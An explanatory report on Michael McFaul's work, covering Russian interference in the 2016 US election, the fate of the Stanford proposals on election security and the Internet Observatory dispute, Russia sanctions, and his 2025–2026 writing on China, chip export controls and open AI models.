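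Officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, sent emails designed to trick Democratic staff into giving up their passwords. They used one stolen login to enter the network of the party's congressional campaign committee, where they compromised about 29 computers. They then used a private connection to reach more than 30 at the Democratic National Committee. They also stole the emails of John Podesta, Clinton's campaign chairman. The GRU published material through two invented identities, DCLeaks and Guccifer 2.0, and passed much of it to WikiLeaks. WikiLeaks released the first Podesta emails on 7 October 2016, less than an hour after *The Washington Post* published a recording of Trump talking crudely about women. McFaul and Kass considered the publication of stolen documents the most effective part of the campaign.

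The Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg, ran social media accounts that posed as Americans. Facebook found 470 of them, which had made 80,000 posts and might have reached 126 million people. Twitter found 3,814. The agency's staff recruited real Americans to hold rallies. The state broadcasters RT and Sputnik attacked Clinton openly, and people with Kremlin connections offered the Trump campaign damaging material about her. Russian hackers probed election-related networks in as many as 21 states and took data on thousands of voters in Illinois. Investigators found no evidence that the hackers had changed any votes.

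### Four proposals and what became of them

**Paper ballots and audits.** In Stanford News' *Ahead of the 2020 election, Stanford experts urge a concerted, national response*, McFaul said, "There is no greater nightmare than a computer being hacked on election day," and named a paper trail as the top priority. Herbert Lin, Stamos, Persily and Andrew Grotto, who wrote the chapter, pointed out that testing can find flaws in voting software but can never prove that none remain, so officials need a record that voters can check and software cannot alter.

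Officials would use this record for a risk-limiting audit. They draw paper ballots at random, compare them with the announced result and continue until the chance of letting a wrong winner stand is below a fixed limit, such as 5 percent. If the sample does not support the result, they count every ballot by hand. In the simplest version, the sample grows with the inverse square of the margin. At a 5 percent limit, a lead of 10 percentage points takes about 600 ballots on average, and a lead of one point about 60,000. The method depends on accurate paper records. The authors worried about machines that print a voter's choices, because a voter who doesn't read the printout will not notice a false one.

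Congress imposed neither requirement, but states expanded the use of paper records on their own. In November 2018, some or all of the voting machines in fourteen states were paperless. By 2024, about 98 percent of American voters lived in places that kept a paper record of votes, with Louisiana the main exception. Georgia's audit of the 2020 presidential race became a hand count of about five million ballots, which confirmed Joe Biden's victory. Risk-limiting audits are still much less common than paper records.

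Most of the Russian online advertisements were about issues such as immigration or police brutality and named no candidate, so election law did not cover them. Persily and Stamos supported the Honest Ads Act, a bill to create a public archive showing each political advertisement, its audience, its price and who paid for it. They wanted the Federal Election Commission, rather than the platforms, to decide which issues counted as political. They also wanted the archive to show where each advertisement's viewers lived and to name the main funders behind front groups.

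Congress has not passed the bill. In 2022 the commission extended its rules on identifying sponsors to more kinds of paid online advertising, but left out most issue advertising. Facebook and Google have kept archives voluntarily. Even the full proposal would have covered only a small part of the 2016 operation, because the Internet Research Agency spent about $100,000 on Facebook advertisements and did most of its work through unpaid posts.

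When one platform removes a network of false accounts, the others may not know the network exists. Stamos, Sergey Sanovich, Grotto and Allison Berke proposed a non-profit clearing house like those that banks and power companies use to warn one another of attacks. Intelligence agencies would quickly declassify technical clues and pass them on, and companies would share their findings with one another and with the government. Congress would loosen the privacy laws that hindered this sharing, and a third party might oversee the exchanges.

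The companies never created such a body for social media. They met informally with the FBI and other agencies before the 2020 election. The government cut back these contacts in 2023 after a federal judge in Louisiana restricted them, and some resumed in 2024. An outside overseer might have provided an account of the meetings that both sides could trust, though it would not have prevented the lawsuit.

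Lin, Christopher Painter and Grotto argued that Russia had interfered because it expected to gain more than it would lose. They said the president should therefore announce the penalty for interference in advance, impose it promptly and make clear that it would end when the interference did. The penalty could be economic sanctions, a travel ban or the publication of true information about officials' corruption. They thought that a reported American operation to knock the Internet Research Agency offline on election day in 2018 came too late and was too quiet to deter anyone.

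The federal government adopted some of these proposals. The Biden administration imposed sanctions in 2021 over interference in the 2020 election, and in September 2024 it charged two RT employees and seized 32 internet domains used in a Russian campaign. Congress did not enact the proposed automatic sanctions. Deterrence did not stop Russia from interfering again in 2024, though nobody knows what it would have tried otherwise.

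One of the report's smaller recommendations, that journalists agree on how to handle stolen material, needed no legislation. According to *The War on America's 2024 Elections* (2024), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research organisation, mainstream reporters did not publish the material Iran hacked from the Trump campaign in 2024. An independent journalist published one of the documents, but it got far less attention than Podesta's emails had.

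In 2025 the second Trump administration dismantled much of the government's side of this work. Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force in February. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the Department of Homeland Security that helps protect elections, put its disinformation staff on leave and stopped funding an information-sharing centre for election officials. Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed the State Department's office on foreign information manipulation in April, saying it and its predecessor had worked to silence Americans. In August Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, announced deep cuts that included the Foreign Malign Influence Center. The platforms could still report their findings, but the government had far fewer people to receive them or warn the public.

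### Did the Russian campaign change votes?

McFaul and Kass wrote that Russia had played "only a marginal role" in the result of the 2016 election, and that nobody could measure its effect precisely. The second claim is easier to defend. They added that a marginal effect might still have mattered, because about 78,000 votes in Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin decided the election.

They called some correlations suggestive, but these are weak. Twelve percent of Bernie Sanders's primary voters said they had voted for Trump, but in 2008, without any Russian leak, surveys found that a larger share of Clinton's primary voters supported John McCain. Black turnout fell from 2012, but Barack Obama was on the ballot that year. The Green candidate Jill Stein won more votes in Wisconsin than Clinton's margin of defeat, but Stein's supporters had many reasons to dislike both major candidates.

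The best direct test of the social media campaign appeared in *Nature Communications* in 2023. Gregory Eady and colleagues surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users several times in 2016 and matched their answers with the posts that could have appeared in their feeds. In the last month of the election campaign, the average respondent could have seen about four posts a day from Russian influence accounts, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from American politicians. One percent of users accounted for 70 percent of the exposure to the Russian accounts. Strong Republicans, who were already likely to vote for Trump, had about nine times as much exposure as Democrats or independents. The researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarisation or votes.

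This is good evidence against a large effect through Twitter. But the study was observational and did not cover Facebook or Instagram. With fewer than 1,500 respondents, it also could not rule out a small effect that would change only a very close election.

Propaganda can persuade people who read it. In a 2024 experiment in *PNAS Nexus*, Josh Goldstein, Stamos and colleagues gave 8,221 Americans articles based on real Russian or Iranian propaganda. About 24 percent of those who had not read an article agreed with its main claim, compared with 47 percent of those who had read the original and 44 percent of those who had read a version written by the language model GPT-3. The experiment ensured that participants saw the articles and measured their opinions immediately. Reaching people who are not already convinced is much harder outside an experiment, which probably explains most of the difference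 from the Twitter results.

FDD's *America Resilient in the Face of Aggressive Foreign Malign Influence* (2024) concluded that foreign campaigns had not significantly affected the 2024 results either, and credited the defences built by governments, companies and researchers. Those defences may have helped, but the Twitter study suggests that much of the material would have changed few minds anyway.

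None of these studies measures the effect of the hacking. Newspapers and television carried Podesta's emails to voters, including people who never saw a Russian account. McFaul and Kass noted that Clinton's ratings fell that October, but the FBI director announced the discovery of a different set of Clinton emails the same month, so the two effects are hard to separate. The case for paper ballots does not depend on persuasion, because an attack on voter rolls or counting machines could disrupt an election without changing anyone's opinion. The evidence since 2019 weakens the case for treating false accounts as a major threat to election results, but does little to weaken the case for protecting campaign emails and voting systems.

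### The Observatory and the charge of censorship

In 2020 the Observatory, the University of Washington and two other organisations formed the Election Integrity Partnership to track false claims about voting. Its analysts grouped suspicious posts into "tickets" and sent some of them to the platforms. Election officials could also report posts to the partnership. It opened 639 tickets covering 4,784 web addresses, and platforms labelled, removed or restricted 35 percent of the addresses, according to the partnership's own report, quoted in The College Fix's *Stanford insists Internet Observatory, which engaged in election-time censorship, will stay open*.

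Critics called this censorship by proxy. The writer Michael Shellenberger (2023) told Congress that CISA had created the partnership and that the partnership had then urged platforms to censor ordinary citizens and elected officials. A House subcommittee under Jim Jordan, a Republican from Ohio, accused the government of outsourcing censorship to the Observatory.

The researchers replied that they had a First Amendment right to study posts and tell companies what they found. According to a statement in a hearing record of the U.S. House of Representatives (2023), the partnership had no control over moderation, and Twitter's staff took no action on posts they thought complied with the company's rules. DiResta rejected the charge of collusion in an interview with Chopra and Pigman (2024), *US disinformation researcher laments 'incredible witch hunt'*.

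The 35 percent figure supports part of each argument. Platforms took no action on most of the reported material, so they were not simply following orders, but the reports did lead to restrictions on some lawful speech by Americans. The partnership had consulted CISA when it was formed, but consultation alone did not make it a front for the agency. McFaul and his co-authors had written mainly about foreign governments, while most of the posts at issue in 2020 were domestic, which made the question of free speech much harder.

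Two states and five individuals sued the Biden administration over its contacts with platforms. They originally named Stanford's researchers as defendants too, but dropped them. Stanford filed a brief in the Supreme Court defending academics' freedom to talk to the government. On 26 June 2024 the court ruled 6–3 in *Murthy v. Missouri* that the plaintiffs lacked standing, the legal right to bring the case, because they had not shown that government pressure caused the restrictions on their posts or was likely to cause more. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for the majority, noted that platforms had often used their own judgement. The court did not decide whether officials had violated the First Amendment.

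The Observatory had already shrunk by then. Stamos left as director in November 2023, and Stanford did not renew DiResta's contract the following June. Platformer's *The Stanford Internet Observatory is being dismantled* reported that other members of the eight-person team had been told to look for work elsewhere and that three lawsuits had cost the university millions of dollars. "Free speech wins again!" Jordan wrote, as quoted in Michigan Public's *A major disinformation research team's future is uncertain after political attacks* (2024).

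Stanford denied that it had dismantled the group because of outside pressure. The Stanford Internet Observatory said that its founding grants were running out, but the lawsuits and hearings had also made it harder to raise money. The observatory said that work on child safety would continue under Jeff Hancock, a communication professor. It also promised some research on misinformation around the 2024 election, which Platformer had said would end, but the team that had tracked elections in real time was gone.

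McFaul directed FSI throughout the dispute, but Stanford's spokespeople, its lawyers and the researchers themselves defended the university publicly. It continued after the team was gone. In the autumn of 2025 Jordan demanded that Hancock preserve records on the Cyber Policy Center's dealings with foreign regulators, according to Public, a news site that Shellenberger founded.

### Sanctions and the parts in Russian weapons

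After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, McFaul returned to a more direct role in policy. That spring he and Andrii Yermak, chief of staff to President Volodymyr Zelensky, formed the International Working Group on Russian Sanctions, an unpaid group of economists, former officials and other specialists. McFaul coordinated it from Stanford. In its papers, the group proposed specific measures governments could adopt to tighten restrictions on Russia's oil, banks and technology imports.

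Its most concrete work was on foreign components in Russian weapons, much of it by economists at the Kyiv School of Economics. They checked lists of parts that Ukrainians had recovered from missiles, drones and other equipment against Russian trade records to see who made the parts and how they reached Russia. A January 2024 paper covered about 2,800 components. Companies based in countries that had imposed sanctions made 95 percent of them, and American companies alone made 72 percent.

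These figures show whose products Russia used, not who sold them to Russia. Many of the chips were ordinary commercial models made in Asian factories and reached Russia through distributors and shell companies, often in China and Hong Kong. The economists also found that Russian imports of "battlefield goods", the items Western governments most wanted to block, were only about 10 percent lower in the first ten months of 2023 than before the sanctions. The group wanted manufacturers to check their distributors much more carefully, and governments to punish intermediaries and the banks that handled their payments.

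The group had an interest in stronger sanctions, since one of its leaders, Yermak, worked for a government at war. The recovered parts are not a random sample of what Russia uses, and counting components treats a cheap connector the same as a processor that a missile cannot fly without. But the finding that Western-branded electronics kept reaching Russia does not depend on the exact percentages. Export controls raised Russia's costs and caused delays but did not cut off the supply, a problem that also affects limits on chip sales to China. Yermak resigned in November 2025 after anti-corruption investigators searched his home.

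### The handover to Colin Kahl

Colin Kahl succeeded McFaul as director on 1 January 2026. Kahl, a political scientist, was under secretary of defense for policy from 2021 to 2023 and had most recently led a Stanford programme on geopolitics and technology, including artificial intelligence. McFaul said that FSI "could not be in better hands", according to the Freeman Spogli Institute, and stayed on as a professor and senior fellow. The Washington Institute's *Michael McFaul* page still listed him as director in February 2026.

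## China, chips and artificial intelligence in McFaul's later work, 2015–2026

McFaul does not call himself a China expert, though he first went there in the late 1980s and later taught it as a case study at Stanford. In 2015 he held a fellowship at the Stanford Center at Peking University, and he returned to teach and do research in 2019 and 2023. For his first project there, he studied whether China might gradually become democratic, as many in the West hoped it would after joining international institutions. McFaul was sceptical, because communist regimes elsewhere had usually ended abruptly. He recalled in 2026 that most specialists eventually agreed China was making no such progress, and that he came to find the question less interesting.

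By then people in Washington were arguing over whether the United States had entered a new Cold War. The first Trump administration's National Security Strategy called China and Russia revisionist powers, states that want to change the international order, and McFaul mostly agreed. He knew Russia and the original Cold War well, but had to learn much more about China to judge the comparison. This work led to his book *Autocrats vs. Democrats: China, Russia, America, and the New Global Disorder*, published in October 2025.

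### A new Cold War, yes and no

McFaul sees a likeness to the Cold War in that two dominant powers again have opposed ideologies and rival ideas of world order, according to a reader's summary, *Autocrats vs. Democrats, by Michael McFaul*, on Pedro Doria's wiki. He also sees differences: the two economies depend on each other, the democracies are divided among themselves, and neither Beijing nor Moscow wants a world revolution.

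McFaul explains changes in American relations with China and Russia by the balance of power, the type of regime and the individuals in charge. He expects more tension when two powers are nearly equal and more cooperation when one is clearly ahead, much as he argued in 2002 that evenly matched opponents inside a country tended to fight when communism ended. But détente began around 1970, just as the Soviet Union was catching up with the American nuclear arsenal, and relations with Russia collapsed after 2012 although Russia was still much weaker. McFaul can point to regimes and leaders here, but his theory is hard to prove wrong because it doesn't specify how much each of the three causes matters.

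McFaul considers Putin's rule much more personal than Xi Jinping's. In his view, Putin's party, United Russia, hardly matters, and nobody in Moscow counts except Putin. Xi has concentrated power too, but the Chinese Communist Party is a real organisation in which regional and central leaders compete over policy. On the podcast Keen On America, McFaul described Putin as an exporter of illiberal nationalism who looks for allies abroad, in Europe and America. Xi, as McFaul sees him, wants more power for China within the existing order while building parallel groupings such as BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation. McFaul thinks both leaders fear democratic ideas.

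The journalist Lily Lynch reviewed the book severely in *Cold War Fixations*, published in The Ideas Letter. Lynch mainly objects that McFaul never defines democracy or autocracy and seems to use "democratic", "liberal" and "pro-Western" interchangeably. Lynch also thinks he has forced a story about values onto an ordinary rivalry over security and resources. One example is Xi's 2024 visit to Belgrade, which McFaul attributes to the affinity between Xi and Serbia's autocratic president. Lynch points out that Xi came on the anniversary of NATO's 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy there and opened a Chinese cultural centre on the site. A shared grievance against NATO explains the visit at least as well as a shared type of regime. Lynch does credit McFaul with the measured conclusion that China is a formidable rival but war is not inevitable.

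The missing definitions matter for policy as well as theory. According to Reason's *A Nostalgic Read for Foreign Policy Elites* (2025), McFaul proposes new international bodies, including one on artificial intelligence, that only democracies could join. Someone would have to decide which countries qualify as democracies.

McFaul does not seem to have answered Lynch in print. In *Reflections on Writing Autocrats vs. Democrats*, he said that he was writing for all Americans, had deliberately left out academic jargon and hoped to start a serious debate. That may be why the definitions are thin, but it doesn't answer Lynch's objection.

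### Selective decoupling

On 18 November 2026, as Trump travelled to China, McFaul published an extract from the book as *How To Manage Tech Competition with China*. He was preparing a paperback edition and asked readers for comments. The extract sets out "selective decoupling", in which the United States would cut economic and technical ties with China where core American interests are at stake and keep or even expand them elsewhere.

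McFaul's first objection to a complete break with China is that it would cost more than $1 trillion in lost American sales over ten years, he estimates. That is roughly a third of one percent of American GDP each year, and someone who expects AI to decide the military balance might accept that cost. His argument that a break would fail is stronger. Western Europe bought Soviet gas during the Cold War despite American objections. The West could not isolate Russia after 2022, and China's economy is many times larger. Developing countries that can get cheaper electric cars or AI models from China will not give them up because the United States objects.

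He also argues that trade makes a war over Taiwan less likely. China imports large amounts of fuel by sea and its factories need foreign components, so Xi has much to lose from an invasion. He would have less to lose if China no longer needed the American economy. McFaul admits that interdependence doesn't guarantee peace. Russia, for example, invaded Ukraine while Europe was its best gas customer.

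| Area | What McFaul would stop | What McFaul would keep or encourage |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Exports of the most sophisticated AI chips | Other semiconductor trade, since a full split would hurt American and Taiwanese firms |
| Research | Collaboration that helps China's military; study in the US by Chinese military and intelligence officers | Some contact between American and Chinese AI researchers |
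| AI companies | American help with Chinese breakthroughs in AI or quantum computing | Room for American firms to compete, including with open models |
| Data | Transfers to China from internet-connected cars | |
| Other trade and investment | Whatever helps China's military or gives its companies unfair advantages | Most of the rest |

The research row is the hardest to apply. A method for training a model more cheaply can help both a hospital and an army, and its inventors may not know which will use it first. McFaul's distinction works for a Chinese officer who applies to an American laboratory, but it helps much less with a civilian researcher whose published work the army can read.

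### Do chip controls defeat themselves?

McFaul concedes that limits on chip exports have led the Chinese Communist Party to spend more on a domestic industry and have provoked Chinese trade restrictions. In December 2024, for example, a day after Washington tightened its chip controls, Beijing banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. These metals are used in electronics and weapons. Beijing suspended the ban in November 2025.

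Critics of the controls draw a stronger conclusion from the same facts. In *Don't Let China's Espionage Become America's Own Goal* (2026), Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington research organisation, argued that broad new restrictions would give Beijing what it wants, a Chinese market for Chinese chips. In November 2025 Chinese authorities reportedly told state-funded data centres to use domestic processors. In January 2026 they discouraged purchases of the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip that Chinese companies were eager to buy. Castro accepts that the United States should keep advanced chips from the Chinese military, but wants it to pursue particular violators. He objects to the AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill that would give Congress notice of proposed sales and a chance to block them. He argues that foreign customers could no longer count on American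 supplies, even when they followed every rule.

Castro is probably right that American companies lose customers because of uncertainty. But the H200 episode weakens the rest of the argument. The Trump administration had already agreed to let Nvidia sell that chip in China, and Beijing still held buyers back. If the Chinese government wants a domestic industry whether or not Washington allows sales, looser controls would supply Chinese AI developers until local chips were good enough, but would not preserve Nvidia's market. The same evidence suggests McFaul conceded too much, since the controls may have sped up a policy that Beijing would have followed anyway.

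The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* develops another objection, that American pressure on China's AI industry ruins the chance of a global framework for AI safety. Events in 2026 have not supported this so far. After Trump and Xi met in Beijing, the two governments agreed to set up a dialogue on AI while many of the chip controls were still in force. Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommended modest goals for it, under the name "AI safety in parallel". But an agreement to talk is only weak evidence that the rivals would accept real limits.

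### The alleged diversion of Nvidia chips

In November 2026 a controversy over Megaspeed, a Singapore company, put chip export controls at the centre of American politics. Megaspeed had reportedly bought about $4.8 billion of Nvidia hardware, and US authorities suspected that it was helping Chinese customers get chips they could not legally buy. Commerce Department officials who inspected a site in Malaysia in 2024 reportedly found Nvidia equipment still in its boxes. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and has hired an American law firm to review its stock and its compliance with export rules. The investigations are still open.

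In *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026), Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations described how the purchases were possible. In the autumn of 2023 the Commerce Department extended its ban to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated. Three weeks later a newly formed Singapore entity took over Megaspeed, and four days after that Nvidia certified it as a cloud provider. Megaspeed ended the year with $5.7 million in cash, then obtained billions in financing and a commitment from the Chinese company Alibaba to be its main customer. Suppliers could ship to Megaspeed without a licence because on paper it was Singaporean.

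Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that he had probably learned around 2025 that some chips might be reaching China illegally. He did not say how many had gone to Megaspeed. Until investigators establish that number, nobody can tell how much the alleged diversion helped Chinese AI.

In his 1 December newsletter, *November 2026*, McFaul (2026) called the prospect of such chips reaching America's main competitor a major national security concern for any president. He found Trump "remarkably unfazed" and complained that the president had not raised the reports when he met Xi in Shenzhen in November. Huang had resigned on 12 November, and Trump intervened to have him reinstated. McFaul compared this intervention to the Soviet Union, where political leaders also chose the heads of enterprises.

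The criticism applies more to the president's conduct than to his administration's policy. On 16 November the Commerce Department filed a rule that took effect three days later, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The department's export-control office announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed work on the rule.

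The rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), covers two of the ways around the earlier controls. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States and the exporter meets reporting requirements. They also need a licence to send the chips to a data centre in any country if they know it will supply a significant amount of computing power to a company headquartered in China. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to obtain a licence. Officials will decide on applications case by case. The computing limits do not apply to the recommendation systems of online shops and social media.

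This is close to selective decoupling in practice. The government restricts computing power that could train an advanced model but leaves a shopping site alone. McFaul's approach also demands a lot of officials and companies, who must trace the owners of every large customer. He had encountered the same problem in his sanctions work, when Western chips kept reaching Russian weapons through intermediaries.

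### The case for a full break

According to McFaul, several strategists close to Trump want a sharp or even complete separation from the Chinese economy. The best evidence for their position in 2026 is the number of loopholes in the partial controls. McGuire points out that American rules still let suppliers sell AI chips to Chinese companies inside the United States. Aivres, the American affiliate of the Chinese server maker Inspur, was a main supplier to Megaspeed, and may have kept supplying it after Nvidia put the company on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025. A ban on all business with Chinese-owned firms would have closed that route without requiring proof of where the chips ended up.

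Neither McGuire nor John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asks for such a ban. Moolenaar welcomed the November rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), saying that the most advanced chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". McFaul takes essentially the same hard line on chips.

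A break with China alone would not have stopped shipments to Singapore or Malaysia either. Elizabeth Dent of the Washington Institute for Near East Policy argued in *The Gulf Is America's Next AI Security Test* (2026) that the next gap may be in the Gulf. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are filling data centres with American chips while keeping close ties to Chinese technology companies. To close every route, Washington would also have to break with much of Asia and the Middle East. Ending sales to firms like Aivres and checking who really owns a data centre's customers would cost far less than giving up trade in goods with no military use. The year's evidence therefore favours stricter controls on chips, which McFaul's framework allows, over the complete separation he rejects.

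### Open models and AI safety

McFaul wants American companies to offer open models, which anyone can download and modify, because he thinks this is the only way to compete with Chinese AI firms around the world. He adds that this should not help the Chinese military with targeting, contribute to the development of the Chinese company DeepSeek or help the Chinese Communist Party collect data on Americans and their allies.

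The two aims conflict because a company cannot choose who downloads a model once it has published it. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers with links to the Chinese army had adapted an early version of Llama, Meta's open model, for military use, although Meta's licence forbade this. In January 2025 DeepSeek released smaller versions of its R1 model, some of which it had built on Llama. An American open model would have to be better than the Chinese ones to give a customer in Kenya or Brazil much reason to switch, but Chinese developers would then have more to gain from copying it.

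The United States can limit, but not eliminate, the help that Chinese developers get from good models published by American companies. Companies can keep their strongest models closed, test the others for dangerous abilities before release, and withhold the training data and methods. Chip controls make it harder for Chinese firms to run a downloaded model for millions of users or to train a better one from it. With these limits, the benefits of publishing models may outweigh the harm.

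McFaul also wants the "free world" to expand cooperation among AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. The international network of these institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. China was not a member, but Singapore and Kenya were. Freedom House rates both countries only partly free, so the network, a favourite example of McFaul's, was not strictly a group of democracies.

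McFaul does not seem to have set out a position on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), the danger of people losing control of such systems, or AI-generated disinformation. Support for safety institutes does not imply a particular view on these questions. In November 2026 he moderated a Stanford talk at which Estonia's prime minister, Kristen Michal, described AI as a tool that should not replace humans. The views on AI in Koliakin's report, *Estonian Prime Minister stresses concerns of Russian threats* (2026), are Michal's, not McFaul's.

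### McFaul's position in December 2026

A year after leaving the directorship, McFaul is a professor of international studies in Stanford's political science department and a senior fellow at both the Freeman Spogli Institute and the Hoover Institution, according to the Freeman Spogli Institute. He is also an analyst for MS NOW, the television channel formerly called MSNBC. He began working for the channel and NBC News in 2014 and stayed with the channel when the two separated. McFaul (2026) counted 50 talks on *Autocrats vs. Democrats* in 17 states during the book's first year in *October 2026*. He writes a newsletter, *McFaul's World*, mostly about Russia, Ukraine and the state of democracy.
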